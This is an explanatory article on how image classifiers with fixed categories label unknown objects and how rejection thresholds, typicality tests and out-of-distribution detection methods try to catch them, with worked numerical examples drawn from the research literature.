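# How image classifiers label unknown objects, and how rejection thresholds try to catch them

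## What a classifier with fixed categories does with an unknown object

An image classifier is a computer program that sorts pictures into categories. Its developers choose the categories in advance, collect example photographs of each, and train a neural network on them by adjusting the network's internal numbers (its weights) until it labels most of the examples correctly. The program then gives every new picture one of those labels, whatever the picture shows. This is harmless as long as every picture belongs to one of the categories. Researchers call this condition the closed-set assumption, and it often fails outside the laboratory. *SmoothOperator* (Bahavan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a diagnostic tool for five skin diseases that receives a photograph of a sixth. The tool may well label the sixth disease as one of the five.

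The categories in the training data are the known classes, and an image whose object belongs to none of them is an unknown input. A plausible guess is that unknown inputs mostly end up in the largest or most varied known classes, but this depends on how the program assigns labels and on what "largest" means.

### From a chair to the label "dog"

A classifier with three known classes, cat, dog and truck, receives a photograph of a wooden chair. Most of the network's computation turns the pixels into a list of numbers, the feature vector f. In this example, f has three numbers. The first is high for pictures that show legs, the second for fur and the third for straight edges. Real networks use hundreds or thousands of numbers, which need not have such clear meanings. For the chair, f = (2.0, 0.5, 1.0).

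The final layer then computes a raw score, the logit, for each known class k:

z_k = w_k·f + b_k

Here w_k is a list of weights for that class, as long as the feature vector. The dot means "multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results", and b_k is a constant, the bias. A function named softmax turns the logits into probabilities. It raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, then divides each result by the total:

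p_k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z_cat) + e^(z_dog) + e^(z_truck))

With some invented weights, the chair fares as follows.

| Class | Weights w | Bias b | Logit z | e^z | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (0.8, 1.2, −0.6) | 0.0 | 1.6 | 4.95 | 0.26 |
| Dog | (1.2, 1.0, −0.4) | 0.1 | 2.6 | 13.46 | 0.69 |
| Truck | (−0.9, −0.8, 2.0) | 0.2 | 0.0 | 1.00 | 0.05 |

The label is the class with the highest probability, so the chair comes out as a dog, with a softmax confidence of 0.69.

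There is no row for "none of these". The division forces the three probabilities to sum to one whatever the picture shows, so softmax cannot return that answer by construction, as Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018) point out in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*. Bahavan and colleagues write the output as the conditional probability of each class, given that the object belongs to one of the known classes. On that reading, 0.69 is the probability of dog if the picture shows a cat, a dog or a truck, and a picture of a chair doesn't meet that condition.

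Softmax confidence also has little room to fall when there are few classes. With three classes, the highest probability can never drop below one third. Softmax probabilities also don't reflect how strong the evidence was overall. Subtracting 10 from every logit in the table leaves the probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between logits. In *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition*, van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues (2026) note that the overall size of the logits holds useful information about unknown inputs, and that this information is lost in softmax.

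Dhamija and colleagues trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, then gave it characters from Devanagari, the script used for Hindi. Most of the characters received a high softmax score for some digit, and their feature vectors overlapped with those of real digits. The Devanagari vectors did tend to be shorter, with an average length of 32 against 95 for digits. This difference was a sign that the characters weren't digits, but the label and its probability mostly didn't reflect it.

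The classifier applies the same arithmetic to every possible feature vector. Each known class has a decision region, the set of all inputs or feature vectors that receive its label, and together these regions fill the whole space, including the parts with no training examples. Geng, Huang and Chen (2018), in *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition*, observe that traditional classifiers give known classes more space than they should, so an unknown object that falls in the excess space is always misclassified. Researchers call the parts of the space far from the training data "open space".

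### Unknown objects and unfamiliar photographs

A picture can look unlike the training pictures and still show an object from one of the classifier's categories. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) compares training photographs of a dog on grass with a test photograph of a dog in a raincoat against a dark background. The test photograph looks quite different, but "dog" is still the correct label. A photograph of a fox might look much more like the training photographs, even though "dog" would be the wrong label for it.

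Researchers call a change in the conditions around a known object a covariate shift, and the appearance of a new kind of object a semantic shift. Formal definitions of semantic shift differ slightly, even when they are meant to cover the same thing, new categories. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a change in the distribution of labels, while Tamang and colleagues define it as a change in the relation between images and labels.

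The distinction matters because the classifier should label the dog in the raincoat but reject the fox. According to *SeNeDiF-OOD* (2026), covariate shift mainly reduces accuracy, whereas semantic shift requires an explicit way to reject inputs. Yang and colleagues mention medical imaging as an exception, since developers there may want the program to reject any image that differs from its training data, even if the object is known.

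Unknown objects also differ in how much they resemble the known classes. A fox has fur, ears and a muzzle like a dog's, while a chair has little in common with a dog besides four legs. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) describes near unknowns, such as the fox, as generally harder to detect than far ones because they overlap in meaning with the training classes. But their labels are easier to explain, because resemblance alone can account for a classifier labeling a fox as a dog. If class size also affects labels, objects like the chair would show it more clearly, because no known label is an obvious fit for them.

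Two heavily overlapping research fields study how to catch unknown inputs. In open-set recognition, a classifier must label known objects correctly and reject unknown ones. In out-of-distribution detection, the task is to tell whether an input comes from a different source than the training data, and researchers usually score it as a yes-or-no question. In practice, the fields differ in how they test their systems. According to *Managing the unknown* (2023), open-set researchers usually split one dataset into known and unknown classes, while out-of-distribution researchers treat one whole dataset as known and draw their unknowns from different datasets. Yang and colleagues add that open-set recognition discourages training on extra images of unknown objects, but van den Bergh and colleagues train several of their open-set systems with such images.

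Some researchers see no deep difference between out-of-distribution detection and open-set recognition. In *Are Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Effective on Large-Scale Datasets?*, Roady, Hayes and colleagues (2019) treat them as one problem at varying levels of difficulty. In *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) found that methods that do well on one field's tests tend to do well on the other's.

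The choice of test images still affects what a result means. Wang and colleagues trained a network on small photographs of everyday objects and animals, then measured its internal activity on two kinds of unknown images. Classes held out from the same dataset produced nearly normal activity in the early layers and diverged only in later ones. Photographs of house numbers, from another dataset, produced very different activity in the early layers but came closer to normal in the later ones. A detector that uses the early layers could therefore catch the house numbers by their texture and image statistics, even if it can't distinguish new kinds of objects from familiar ones.

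### Three meanings of "large"

A class can be large in the sense that it has many training images, that its members differ a lot from one another, or that it has a large decision region. Researchers usually measure the differences among members, or spread, as the variance of their feature vectors.

The class with the most images can easily differ from the class with the most varied images. Suppose the developers of the three-class program collect 5,000 photographs of Persian cats on the same sofa, 1,000 of dogs of every breed, and 500 of fairly similar trucks. Cat has the most images, but dog is the most varied class.

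Truck can still have the largest decision region. To see how, reduce the feature vector to two numbers, so that each class's weights become an arrow on a flat page. Let the arrows have equal length and the biases be zero. Since cats and dogs share many features, put their arrows 40 degrees apart, with the truck arrow pointing away at 160 degrees from each. A feature vector now receives the label of the arrow nearest to it in direction. Truck takes 160 of the 360 degrees, and cat and dog get 100 each. The class with the fewest photographs covers 44% of all directions simply because it has no close neighbour. (Directions are the sensible thing to count here, since all three regions stretch out to infinity.)

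In real datasets, too, categories with similar numbers of images can differ in how much those images vary. ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, has roughly the same number of training images in each of its 1,000 categories, but *Adaptive Multi-prompt Contrastive Network for Few-shot Out-of-distribution Detection* (2025) points out that a narrow class such as "Persian cat" varies much less than a broad one such as "dog".

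The number of training images in a class and the diversity of its features are related. *Delving into Semantic Scale Imbalance* (2022) measured this diversity while adding training images. Diversity grew faster than the image count when images were few, and later levelled off. Deleting most of a class's images therefore probably reduces its diversity too, so an experimenter cannot attribute the result to the image count alone.

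### Rejecting an input, and measuring the errors

The usual remedy for forced labels is to let the program reject an input. It computes a score for each input and compares the score with a fixed number, the rejection threshold. If the score reaches the threshold, the program gives the best match among its known labels. Otherwise, it outputs "unknown". The score may be the softmax confidence, the highest logit or something more elaborate.

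This rule can go wrong in two ways. With a threshold of 0.6 on softmax confidence, the chair passes at 0.69 and the program calls it a dog, which is a false acceptance. Raise the threshold to 0.8 and the program rejects the chair, but it also rejects a blurry photograph of a real dog that scored 0.75, which is a false rejection. Moving the threshold trades one error for the other. (A cat that passes as a dog is an ordinary misclassification, and the threshold was never meant to address it.)

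FPR95, short for "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate", describes one point on that trade-off. The tester sets the threshold so that 95% of known images pass, then reports the share of unknown images that also pass. If 400 out of 1,000 unknown images pass, FPR95 is 40%, and lower is better. Papers differ on which group they count as "positive", so readers should check. *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* (2025), for example, treats the unknown images as the positives.

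AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes performance across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen known image scores higher than a randomly chosen unknown one, counting ties as half. A useless score gives 50% and a perfect one 100%. Wang and colleagues used AUROC to compare easy and hard unknowns on a collection of 200 bird species, some known and the rest unknown. With softmax confidence as the score, AUROC was 88% for unknown species that resembled the known ones less and 79% for those that resembled them more. On ImageNet, the same comparison gave 80% and 75%.

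Similarity between known and unknown classes does not fully explain the results. Van den Bergh and colleagues ran three ImageNet tests, each with greater similarity than the last. The same kind of score gave 95%, 80% and 86%, so the worst result came from the second test rather than the third, where similarity was greatest.

*Large-Scale Open-Set Classification Protocols for ImageNet* (2022) criticises AUROC for not measuring whether the known images that pass get the right labels. Dhamija and colleagues introduced the open-set classification rate (OSCR) curve, which plots, for every threshold, the share of known images that pass with the correct label against the share of unknown images that pass with any label. The whole curve is worth looking at because results can change sharply with the threshold. Dhamija and colleagues' digit classifier accepted and correctly labelled 90% of the digits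 at a threshold that let through 10% of the Devanagari characters, but only 8% of the digits at a stricter threshold that let through 1% of the characters.

Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it. *GHOST* (2025) warns against relying on that number because it combines results from all thresholds, while a system in use has only one. The curve also averages over known images, so when class sizes are unequal, a class with many test images can dominate it.

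### The hypothesis that large classes absorb unknown objects

FPR95, AUROC and OSCR curves don't record which label a falsely accepted image received. A chair accepted as a dog counts the same as a chair accepted as a truck. Two classifiers could therefore have identical results on all three measures even if one put every falsely accepted image in a single class and the other spread them evenly across classes. Seeing the difference requires tallying the labels each classifier gives to many unknown images.

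The hypothesis is that large classes receive more of the unknown images than small ones. With K known classes and no such bias, each label would receive about 1/K of the unknown images. Each meaning of "large" gives a separate version of the hypothesis. A class with many training images might receive more because a network that favours common labels makes fewer mistakes during training. A class with a wide spread might receive more because a probability model that treats classes as clouds of points tends to assign distant points to the widest cloud. A class with a large decision region would receive more almost by definition if unknown inputs scattered evenly over the space, but photographs of real objects do not scatter evenly, and a huge region may receive almost none of them.

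A lopsided tally could also arise because the unknown objects happen to look like one class. In the worked example, the classifier labeled the chair a dog largely because the chair has legs and the weights for "dog" raise the score when legs are present. The tally is therefore weak evidence by itself. A better test would train the same classifier twice, changing only the number or variety of dog photographs, and show both versions the same chairs.

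## Why probability models send distant points to the most variable class

The clearest support for the idea that widely spread classes attract unknown objects comes from classifiers much simpler than neural networks. These classifiers treat each known class as a cloud of points in feature space, dense in the middle and sparser further out. They give a new point the label of the class most likely to have produced it. No class is likely to have produced a point far from all the clouds, but the density of a wide cloud falls off more slowly than that of a narrow one, so the widest class is usually the least unlikely source.

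### A score for each class

The standard model of such a cloud is the Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. The Gaussian for class k has a mean μ_k, the centre of the cloud, and a covariance matrix Σ_k, a square table of the variance of each feature and how much each pair of features varies together. Developers estimate both from the class's training examples.

Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a point x belongs to class k. This is proportional to the prior P(k), which is how common the class is, multiplied by the density of the class's cloud at x. UC Berkeley's *Gaussian Discriminant Analysis* (2018) takes the logarithm of that product and drops the parts that are the same for every class, which leaves a score:

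S_k(x) = ln P(k) − ½ ln|Σ_k| − ½ (x − μ_k)ᵀ Σ_k⁻¹ (x − μ_k)

The number of training images in a class affects its score through the log prior, ln P(k), because developers usually set P(k) to the class's share of the training data.

The determinant |Σ_k| measures the volume of the cloud. If the features are uncorrelated, it is the product of their variances. A wide cloud has the same total probability as a narrow one but spreads it over more space, so its density at the centre is lower. The log-determinant therefore lowers the score of a wide class by the same amount at every point.

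The last term contains the square of the Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance from x to the class mean measured in the class's own standard deviations. As x moves away, this term grows without limit, but more slowly for a more variable class.

The label is the class with the highest score, and softmax turns the scores into class probabilities, as it does with logits. In quadratic discriminant analysis, each class has its own covariance matrix, and the boundaries between classes are quadratic curves. In linear discriminant analysis, all classes share one matrix, so the quadratic terms cancel and the boundaries are straight.

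### Two classes on a line

With a single feature, the covariance matrix shrinks to one variance. Let class A have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and class B mean 10 and standard deviation 4. With equal priors, the log prior makes no difference, and the scores are:

S_A(x) = −x²/2

S_B(x) = −1.39 − (x − 10)²/32

The 1.39 is ln 4, from the log-determinant. Setting the two scores equal and multiplying by 32 gives 15x² + 20x − 144.4 = 0, whose solutions are −3.84 and 2.51. Class A scores higher between those two values, and class B scores higher everywhere else, including at every point left of −3.84.

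With equal priors and unequal variances, there is always a crossing on each side of the narrow class's mean, but the left-hand one is easy to overlook. *Linear and Quadratic Discriminant Analysis* (Ghojogh and Crowley, 2019) begins with a single crossing between the two means, which here would be the one at 2.51. *Pattern Classification* (Duda, Hart and Stork, 2001) includes a drawing of a one-dimensional case in which one class's region lies on both sides of the other's.

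The point −10 is 10 units from A's mean and 20 from B's, but it is 10 standard deviations from A's mean and only 5 from B's. The scores are −50 for A and −13.9 for B. That difference of 36.1 corresponds to odds of about 5 quadrillion to one in favour of B, so B's class probability is almost exactly 1.

The log-determinant slightly offsets this result by widening the narrow class's region. Without it, the label would go to whichever mean was fewer standard deviations away, and A's interval would run only from −3.33 to 2. But the term is constant, so the squared distance outweighs it for distant points.

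### Where the argument holds

The result depends on letting each class have its own variance. Suppose the developers instead use one shared variance of 8.5, the average of 1 and 16. The boundary is then at 5, halfway between the means, and the model assigns the point −10 to A with odds of about 46 million to one. The model with separate variances has the same class means but gives this point the other label, also with near certainty.

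Sharing a covariance matrix across classes is common and often hard to avoid. *Cellwise Robust Discriminant Analysis* (2026) explains that separate matrices are infeasible when some classes have too few examples. With 512 features, a covariance matrix has 131,328 distinct entries, and if a class has fewer than 513 examples, its matrix has no inverse and the score can't be computed. Tail classes are the most likely to have too few examples.

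*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) points out that the shared-covariance model's class probabilities have the same form as the softmax probabilities from a neural network's final layer. The argument from class spread therefore doesn't carry over directly to softmax networks.

When the variances differ, the number of training images affects the labels of distant points much less than spread does. If A had 100 times as many training images as B, its interval would grow only to between −5.13 and 3.79. A would need about 5 quadrillion times as many images as B to change the label of −10. When the variances are the same, image counts can matter much more near the classes. If both standard deviations were 4 and A had 23 times as many images, the boundary would move from 5 to just past 10, so a point at B's mean would get the label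 A. Duda and colleagues illustrate the same effect with priors so unequal that the boundary no longer lies between the means.

The near-certainty at −10 also comes from the shape of the Gaussian curve, whose tails thin out extremely fast. Suppose we replace both Gaussians with Cauchy curves, which have a similar hump but much heavier tails, centred at 0 and 10 with widths (half the width of the hump at half its height) of 1 and 4. A's interval then runs from −10.29 to 3.63, so the point −10 goes to A, though only with probability 0.51. The most distant points still go to B, the wider class, but its probability levels off at 0.8 instead of approaching 1 as it does with Gaussians. The training data contain almost no points that far out, so nobody can use them to check the shape of the tails.

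With several features, a class can be wide in one direction and narrow in another. For example, suppose A has its mean at (0, 0) and standard deviations of 1 horizontally and 5 vertically, while B has its mean at (10, 0) and standard deviations of 4 horizontally and 2 vertically. The model assigns the point (−40, 0) to B but (0, 40) to A. Far enough out, points in about 72% of directions go to B and the rest go to A.

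In this example, which class is more variable depends on the measure. A has the larger total variance (26 versus 20), but B has the larger determinant (64 versus 25). A single measure of spread, such as total variance, can therefore give the wrong answer about which class gets the distant points. Far enough out in the direction of a unit vector u, points go to the class with the smallest value of uᵀΣ_k⁻¹u. One class gets the distant points in every direction only if it has the smallest value in every direction.

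This applies only to points far from the known classes, and an unknown object may not produce one. If the chair's feature were 0.5, it would get the label A with high probability. The Devanagari characters that Dhamija and colleagues showed to their digit classifier had shorter feature vectors than the digits, which puts many of them nearer the middle of the space than the outside. So even where the Gaussian model is right, whether the most variable class collects unknown objects depends on where those objects fall.

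### Chow's rule rejects ambiguous points

The oldest well-known method for rejecting inputs would not catch the point −10. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) describes this method, an optimal rule for a classifier that may decline to answer. The rule rejects any input whose highest class probability is below a threshold.

Suppose a wrong label has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of c. If the highest class probability is p, giving the most probable label has an expected loss of 1 − p, so rejecting has the lower expected loss when p is below 1 − c. In an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), c is 0.2, so the classifier gives a label only when the probability is above 0.8.

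For classes A and B, a threshold of 0.8 rejects the points from 2 to 2.94 and from −4.28 to −3.33, two narrow strips around the boundaries where A and B are about equally plausible. Every point further out passes. The model assigns −100 an even higher class probability than −10, and both would still pass at a threshold of 0.999999.

Chow's reasoning is sound, but it assumes that the input belongs to one of the known classes and that the class probabilities are correct. Under those assumptions, no other rule makes fewer errors at the same rejection rate. The second assumption can fail even without unknown objects. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and reports better results on remote-sensing images with separate thresholds for the classes. Separate thresholds on class probability still wouldn't reject the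 point at −10, because B's probability there is practically 1.

The 2021 survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* distinguishes ambiguity rejection from novelty rejection, which turns away inputs that are too different from the training data. Chow's rule performs ambiguity rejection. Novelty rejection needs a measure of how far an input is from the known classes, and class probabilities don't provide one because they depend only on differences between scores.

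One way to avoid this is to add a very wide distribution for inputs outside the known classes. *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know* (Meinke and Hein, 2019) does this with two sets of Gaussians, one for known data and one for unknown data. The class probabilities are a weighted average of the classifier's usual output and an even split, 1/M for each of M classes. The even split gets more weight where the density of the unknown data is higher. Meinke and Hein prove that if every Gaussian in the unknown set is wider than every one in the known set, all class probabilities approach 1/M far from the training data.

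In the two-class example, a wide Gaussian with mean 5 and standard deviation 20 would be enough. Its density at −10 is about 40,000 times that of B, so with equal weight on known and unknown data, B's probability falls from almost 1 to almost exactly one half, and a threshold of 0.8 would reject the point. Distant points now go to the added Gaussian for the same reason they went to the widest class before. Meinke and Hein note that their adjustment changes only the confidence, not the order of the classes, so without a threshold −10 would still be labelled B.

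### Typicality looks at one class at a time

Another remedy is to check how ordinary the point would be for its assigned class. *Derivation and Applications of Probabilistic Measures of Class Membership*, a 1992 paper by Foody, Campbell and colleagues on satellite and aerial images, calls this typicality. It is the probability that a genuine member of the class would lie at least as far from the class mean as the point does. A typicality of 0.05 means that only one member in twenty lies at least that far from the mean.

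The point −10 lies 5 standard deviations from B's mean, so its typicality is about 0.0000006. Any sensible typicality threshold rejects it. The table compares Chow's rule at a threshold of 0.8 with a typicality test at a threshold of 0.05.

| Point | Label | Class probability | Chow's rule | Typicality for that label | Typicality test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 0.99 | pass | 1.00 | pass |
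| 2.7 | B | 0.64 | reject | 0.07 | pass |
| 10 | B | almost 1 | pass | 1.00 | pass |
| −10 | B | almost 1 | pass | 0.0000006 | reject |

The tests give different results for 2.7 as well as for −10. The point 2.7 fits B acceptably, but it fits A nearly as well. A system that has to catch both ambiguous points like 2.7 and distant points like −10 needs both tests.

The typicality of a given distance depends on the number of features. The typicality calculation compares the squared scaled distance with a chi-squared distribution that has one degree of freedom per feature. With one feature, almost no members of a class lie more than 5 standard deviations from the mean, but with 25 features about 46% do, because small deviations in many features add up. A distance threshold chosen for a few features would reject most known inputs in a space with hundreds.

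The typicality test also doesn't entirely remove the wide class's advantage. Suppose unknown inputs were spread evenly between −50 and 50. Without rejection, the classifier would label about 94% of them B. The typicality test at 0.05 accepts only points from −1.96 to 1.96 as A and from 2.51 to 17.84 as B, so it rejects about 81% of the unknown inputs. But about 80% of those that pass are still labeled B, because the test has to accept a wide range of points for a class whose members vary a lot.

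### Crop fields and heathland

Foody and colleagues tried both measures on real land cover. Their first study used radar images of farmland around Feltwell in Norfolk, England, taken on four dates in 1986, to tell spring barley, sugar beet and winter wheat apart. Each field had four features, its average brightness on each date. They fitted a Gaussian to each crop's 12 training fields, then classified another 90 fields, 30 per crop.

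The classifier got 10 of the 90 fields wrong. Its kappa, a measure of accuracy that corrects for agreement by chance, was 83.33%. Class probability helped somewhat in finding the errors. Wheat fields had an average probability of 0.859 when the label was right and 0.700 when it was wrong. For barley fields, the averages were 0.925 and 0.747. Class probability was almost useless for sugar beet, because the classifier labelled two beet fields as barley with an average probability of 0.991, compared with 0.994 for the beet fields it got right.

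Rejecting fields with a typicality below 0.05 left 13 unclassified, including both of those beet fields. Kappa rose to 90.21% on the remaining 77, of which 5 were still misclassified. However, 8 of the 13 rejected fields had been labelled correctly, including 6 beet fields. If the Gaussians had fitted well, only four or five of the 90 fields should have fallen below the threshold. Twelve fields is a small sample for estimating a crop's four means and ten distinct covariance entries, so the fitted distributions may well have been too narrow.

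Foody and colleagues calculated that keeping the 13 fields and correcting their labels by ground survey would give a kappa of 91.66% over all 90 fields. This would require 13 visits instead of 90.

However, the 90 test fields contained only the three crops that the classifier had learned, so none was an unknown input. Farmers in the area also grew potatoes and carrots, but the test included neither. The study shows that typicality can find odd-looking members of known classes, including some that class probability misses. The paper says, citing earlier work by Foody, that gains are larger when some cases belong to untrained classes, but the Feltwell numbers don't measure this.

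The other study, on heathland in Surrey, suited class probability better. Dry heath there shades gradually into wet heath and bog, and the researchers recorded the plants at 15 sites along a line across this transition. Both measures followed the actual mix of vegetation closely, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.92, and class probability did best. The ordinary labels were wrong at two sites. The task was to judge how much each site resembled one known class rather than another, and class probability makes that comparison.

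## How neural networks choose a label far from their training data

How a neural network labels an unfamiliar input depends heavily on the length of the input's feature vector. If the vector is long, the network gives high confidence to the class that best matches the vector's direction. If it is very short, the biases in the final layer determine the label. That layer has no variances, so it can't favour the widest class the way a Gaussian classifier does.

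The chair from the worked example shows both effects. Its feature vector was (2.0, 0.5, 1.0). The table gives the class probabilities after multiplying all three numbers by the same factor.

| Factor | Cat | Dog | Truck | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 | almost 0 | dog |
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.69 | 0.05 | dog |
| 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.32 | dog |
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.37 | truck |

When the vector is scaled by 0, only the biases remain (0.0, 0.1 and 0.2), so the label is truck. Truck's bias is only slightly larger than the others, so the label changes from dog to truck only when the vector shrinks below 4% of its original length.

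### Long feature vectors

Softmax depends on the gaps between logits, so widening them raises the confidence. Logits of 2 and 1 give the first class a probability of 0.73. Multiplying both by 10 widens the gap from 1 to 10, and the probability rises to 0.99995.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that magnifying almost any input far enough has this effect. Their theorem covers networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions. Within each region, the logits are linear:

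z_k = v_k·x + a_k

Here x is the list of pixel values, and v_k and a_k stay fixed throughout the region.

Multiplying every pixel of an image x by a growing factor α moves the image along a straight path. The regions are convex, so the path can't return to one it has left, and because there are finitely many regions, it must eventually stay in one. From then on, the logit of class k is α(v_k·x) + a_k. If one class has the largest v_k·x, the gap between its logit and each of the others grows linearly with α, and its softmax confidence approaches 1.

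The theorem requires that no two classes have the same v_k in any region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition for a trained network. It doesn't cover directions in which two classes tie exactly, but these are a negligible share of all directions. The proof doesn't automatically extend to smooth alternatives to ReLU. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) measured a network with one such alternative, GELU, and found that its outputs diverged on both sides of the training data.

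As α grows, the constants a_k, and therefore the biases, stop mattering. The formula doesn't include the number of training images in a class or how much they vary, so these can influence the winner only through training, which sets v_k. The theorem therefore guarantees that the network will assign a distant input to some class with near-certain confidence, but it gives no reason to expect that class to be the largest or most varied.

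A threshold on softmax confidence can't catch these inputs. Dividing all the logits by a constant, a common remedy for overconfidence, doesn't help, because the confidence still approaches 1 as inputs move farther from the training data. By contrast, Hein and colleagues prove that a radial basis function network, whose units respond only near particular training points, gives each of K classes a probability close to 1/K far from the data.

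Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, which limits how far a real image can be magnified, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to images. Hein and colleagues multiplied images of random noise by a growing factor until the network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles) and 28.1 for one trained on house numbers. When they forced the pixels back into the valid range, at least 98.7% of the images still had a confidence above 95%.

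The CIFAR-10 network was less confident on real images of unknown objects than on its own test images, whereas confidence rises when noise is magnified. Its average confidence was 0.95 on its own test images, 0.80 on house numbers and 0.74 on photographs of classrooms. The drop was small, and a threshold that accepted 95% of the CIFAR-10 images also accepted 78% of the house numbers.

### Short feature vectors and the best constant answer

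Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) argue in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that predictions on unfamiliar inputs usually drift towards one fixed answer. This answer, which they call the optimal constant solution, would give the lowest average training loss if the network had to ignore its input.

Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Suppose a network gives every image the same probabilities, with p_k for class k, and a share π_k of the training images belong to that class. Its average loss is −Σ π_k ln p_k, which is lowest when each p_k equals the class frequency π_k. For 5,000 cats, 1,000 dogs and 500 trucks, the best probabilities are therefore 0.77, 0.15 and 0.08, with an average loss of 0.69. Giving each class a probability of 1/3 would give a loss of 1.10.

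Kang and colleagues tested their hypothesis on eight datasets, mostly of images, with three different loss functions. The test sets included corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs and sketches of ImageNet categories. To measure how unfamiliar each test set was, they trained a simple classifier to tell it apart from the training data. A score of 0.5 meant the classifier could not separate the two, and 1 meant it separated them perfectly. They also measured the distance between the network's predictions and the constant answer. For the cross-entropy networks they used KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The predictions came closer to the constant answer as the test sets became more unfamiliar.

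They also examined the layers of networks trained on digits and on CIFAR-10. As they rotated the digits or added noise to the photographs, the feature vectors aligned less well with the weights of the later layers, so the signal shrank as it passed through the network. Setting the signal at a late layer to zero left only the biases to determine the output, which closely matched the constant answer.

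Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, offer a reason why the biases would hold this answer. They prove that, under certain symmetry conditions, a simplified network with bias terms learns the constant answer before it learns to tell inputs apart. Image networks trained on digits and CIFAR-10 went through the same early phase. Removing the biases doesn't necessarily prevent it, because features shared by all inputs can have the same effect.

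Later training can still change the biases. Kang and colleagues analysed a simplified network with two classes, labelled +1 and −1, and found that its final bias is proportional to the sum of the labels of the training examples nearest the decision boundary. The bias therefore favours the larger class only if it has more of those nearest examples. If 90% of the images belong to one class but the nearest examples are split evenly between the two, the bias is zero.

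Kang and colleagues report two exceptions to the drift. Adversarial digits, which an attacker has altered slightly to cause errors, produced longer feature vectors than normal digits and predictions further from the constant. The other exception was a network that estimates age from photographs of faces. Blurring the faces moved its predictions towards the constant, but speckled noise moved them away, towards older ages. Kang and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

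These experiments provide limited evidence about unknown objects for two reasons. The test images showed known classes under unfamiliar conditions, such as a rotated 6 or a noisy car, so none showed an object outside those classes. The second reason is that CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in each class, so the constant answer is an even split, and a network whose logits merely shrank would also move towards an even split. Kang and colleagues acknowledge this alternative for cross-entropy, but argue against it using networks trained with a different loss, whose predicted variance grew on unfamiliar inputs. The claim that a classifier trained on unbalanced classes drifts towards its largest class therefore depends more on the mechanism than on these measurements.

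### What happens when one class has 70% of the images

If the drift occurs, class frequencies strongly affect rejection. With ten equally common classes, the constant answer has a confidence of 0.1, and a threshold of 0.5 rejects it. If one class has 70% of the images, the constant answer gives that class a confidence of 0.7, and the same threshold accepts it. An object with no recognisable features would then get the label of the largest class.

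Most unknown objects have some recognisable features. Suppose one looks a little like a frog, and its features raise only the logit for "frog", one of the nine small classes. Suppose also that each class's bias equals the logarithm of its frequency. In the unbalanced classifier, the largest class has 21 times as many images as "frog", so its bias is higher by ln 21, or 3.04.

| Added to frog logit | Ten equal classes | One class with 70% |
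|---|---|---|
| 0 | tie at 0.10, reject | largest class 0.70, accept |
| 2 | frog 0.45, reject | largest class 0.58, accept |
| 3 | frog 0.69, accept | largest class 0.43, reject |
| 4 | frog 0.86, accept | frog 0.65, accept |

The balanced classifier rejects inputs with weak evidence and accepts those with strong evidence. The unbalanced one accepts both and rejects only a narrow band in between, where "frog" and the largest class are about equally probable. A threshold above 0.7 would catch the featureless inputs, but it would also cause more false rejections.

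Kang and colleagues tried changing the constant answer. Their network predicted the reward for each possible action instead of class probabilities. The reward was +1 for naming the correct class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equal classes, naming the same class every time gives an average reward of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5, so the best constant answer is to abstain. The network abstained more often as they added noise to photographs of cars, whereas a standard classifier had no option to abstain. With these rewards, abstaining would remain the best constant answer unless one class made up more than 80% of the images.

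### The familiarity hypothesis

Rotation and noise can shorten a feature vector, and an unknown object often does too, even in a clear photograph. In *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, Dietterich and Guyer (2022) attribute this to the features that training produces, which respond to patterns useful for recognising the known classes, such as fur or wheels. A new kind of object usually has fewer of these patterns, so fewer features respond and the highest logit falls. On this view, a low logit shows that familiar features are missing but is little evidence that new ones are present.

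Dietterich and Guyer trained a network on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and counted how many features had a value above 1 for each image. Images of the six known classes averaged about 10 such features, and images of the other four averaged about 6.

Backgrounds could have caused this difference, so the researchers ran a second experiment with PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs with outlines drawn around the objects. They trained a network on eight kinds of object, then blurred only the area inside the outline. Any feature whose value changed must have depended at least partly on the object. They focused on features that weakened under blurring and normally raised the logit of the correct class. In 857 photographs of seven unknown kinds of object, the responses of these features explained nearly all the variation in the highest logit. In the photograph where the highest logit was smallest,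 these features accounted for 6.2 of the 7.5 units by which it fell short of its usual value.

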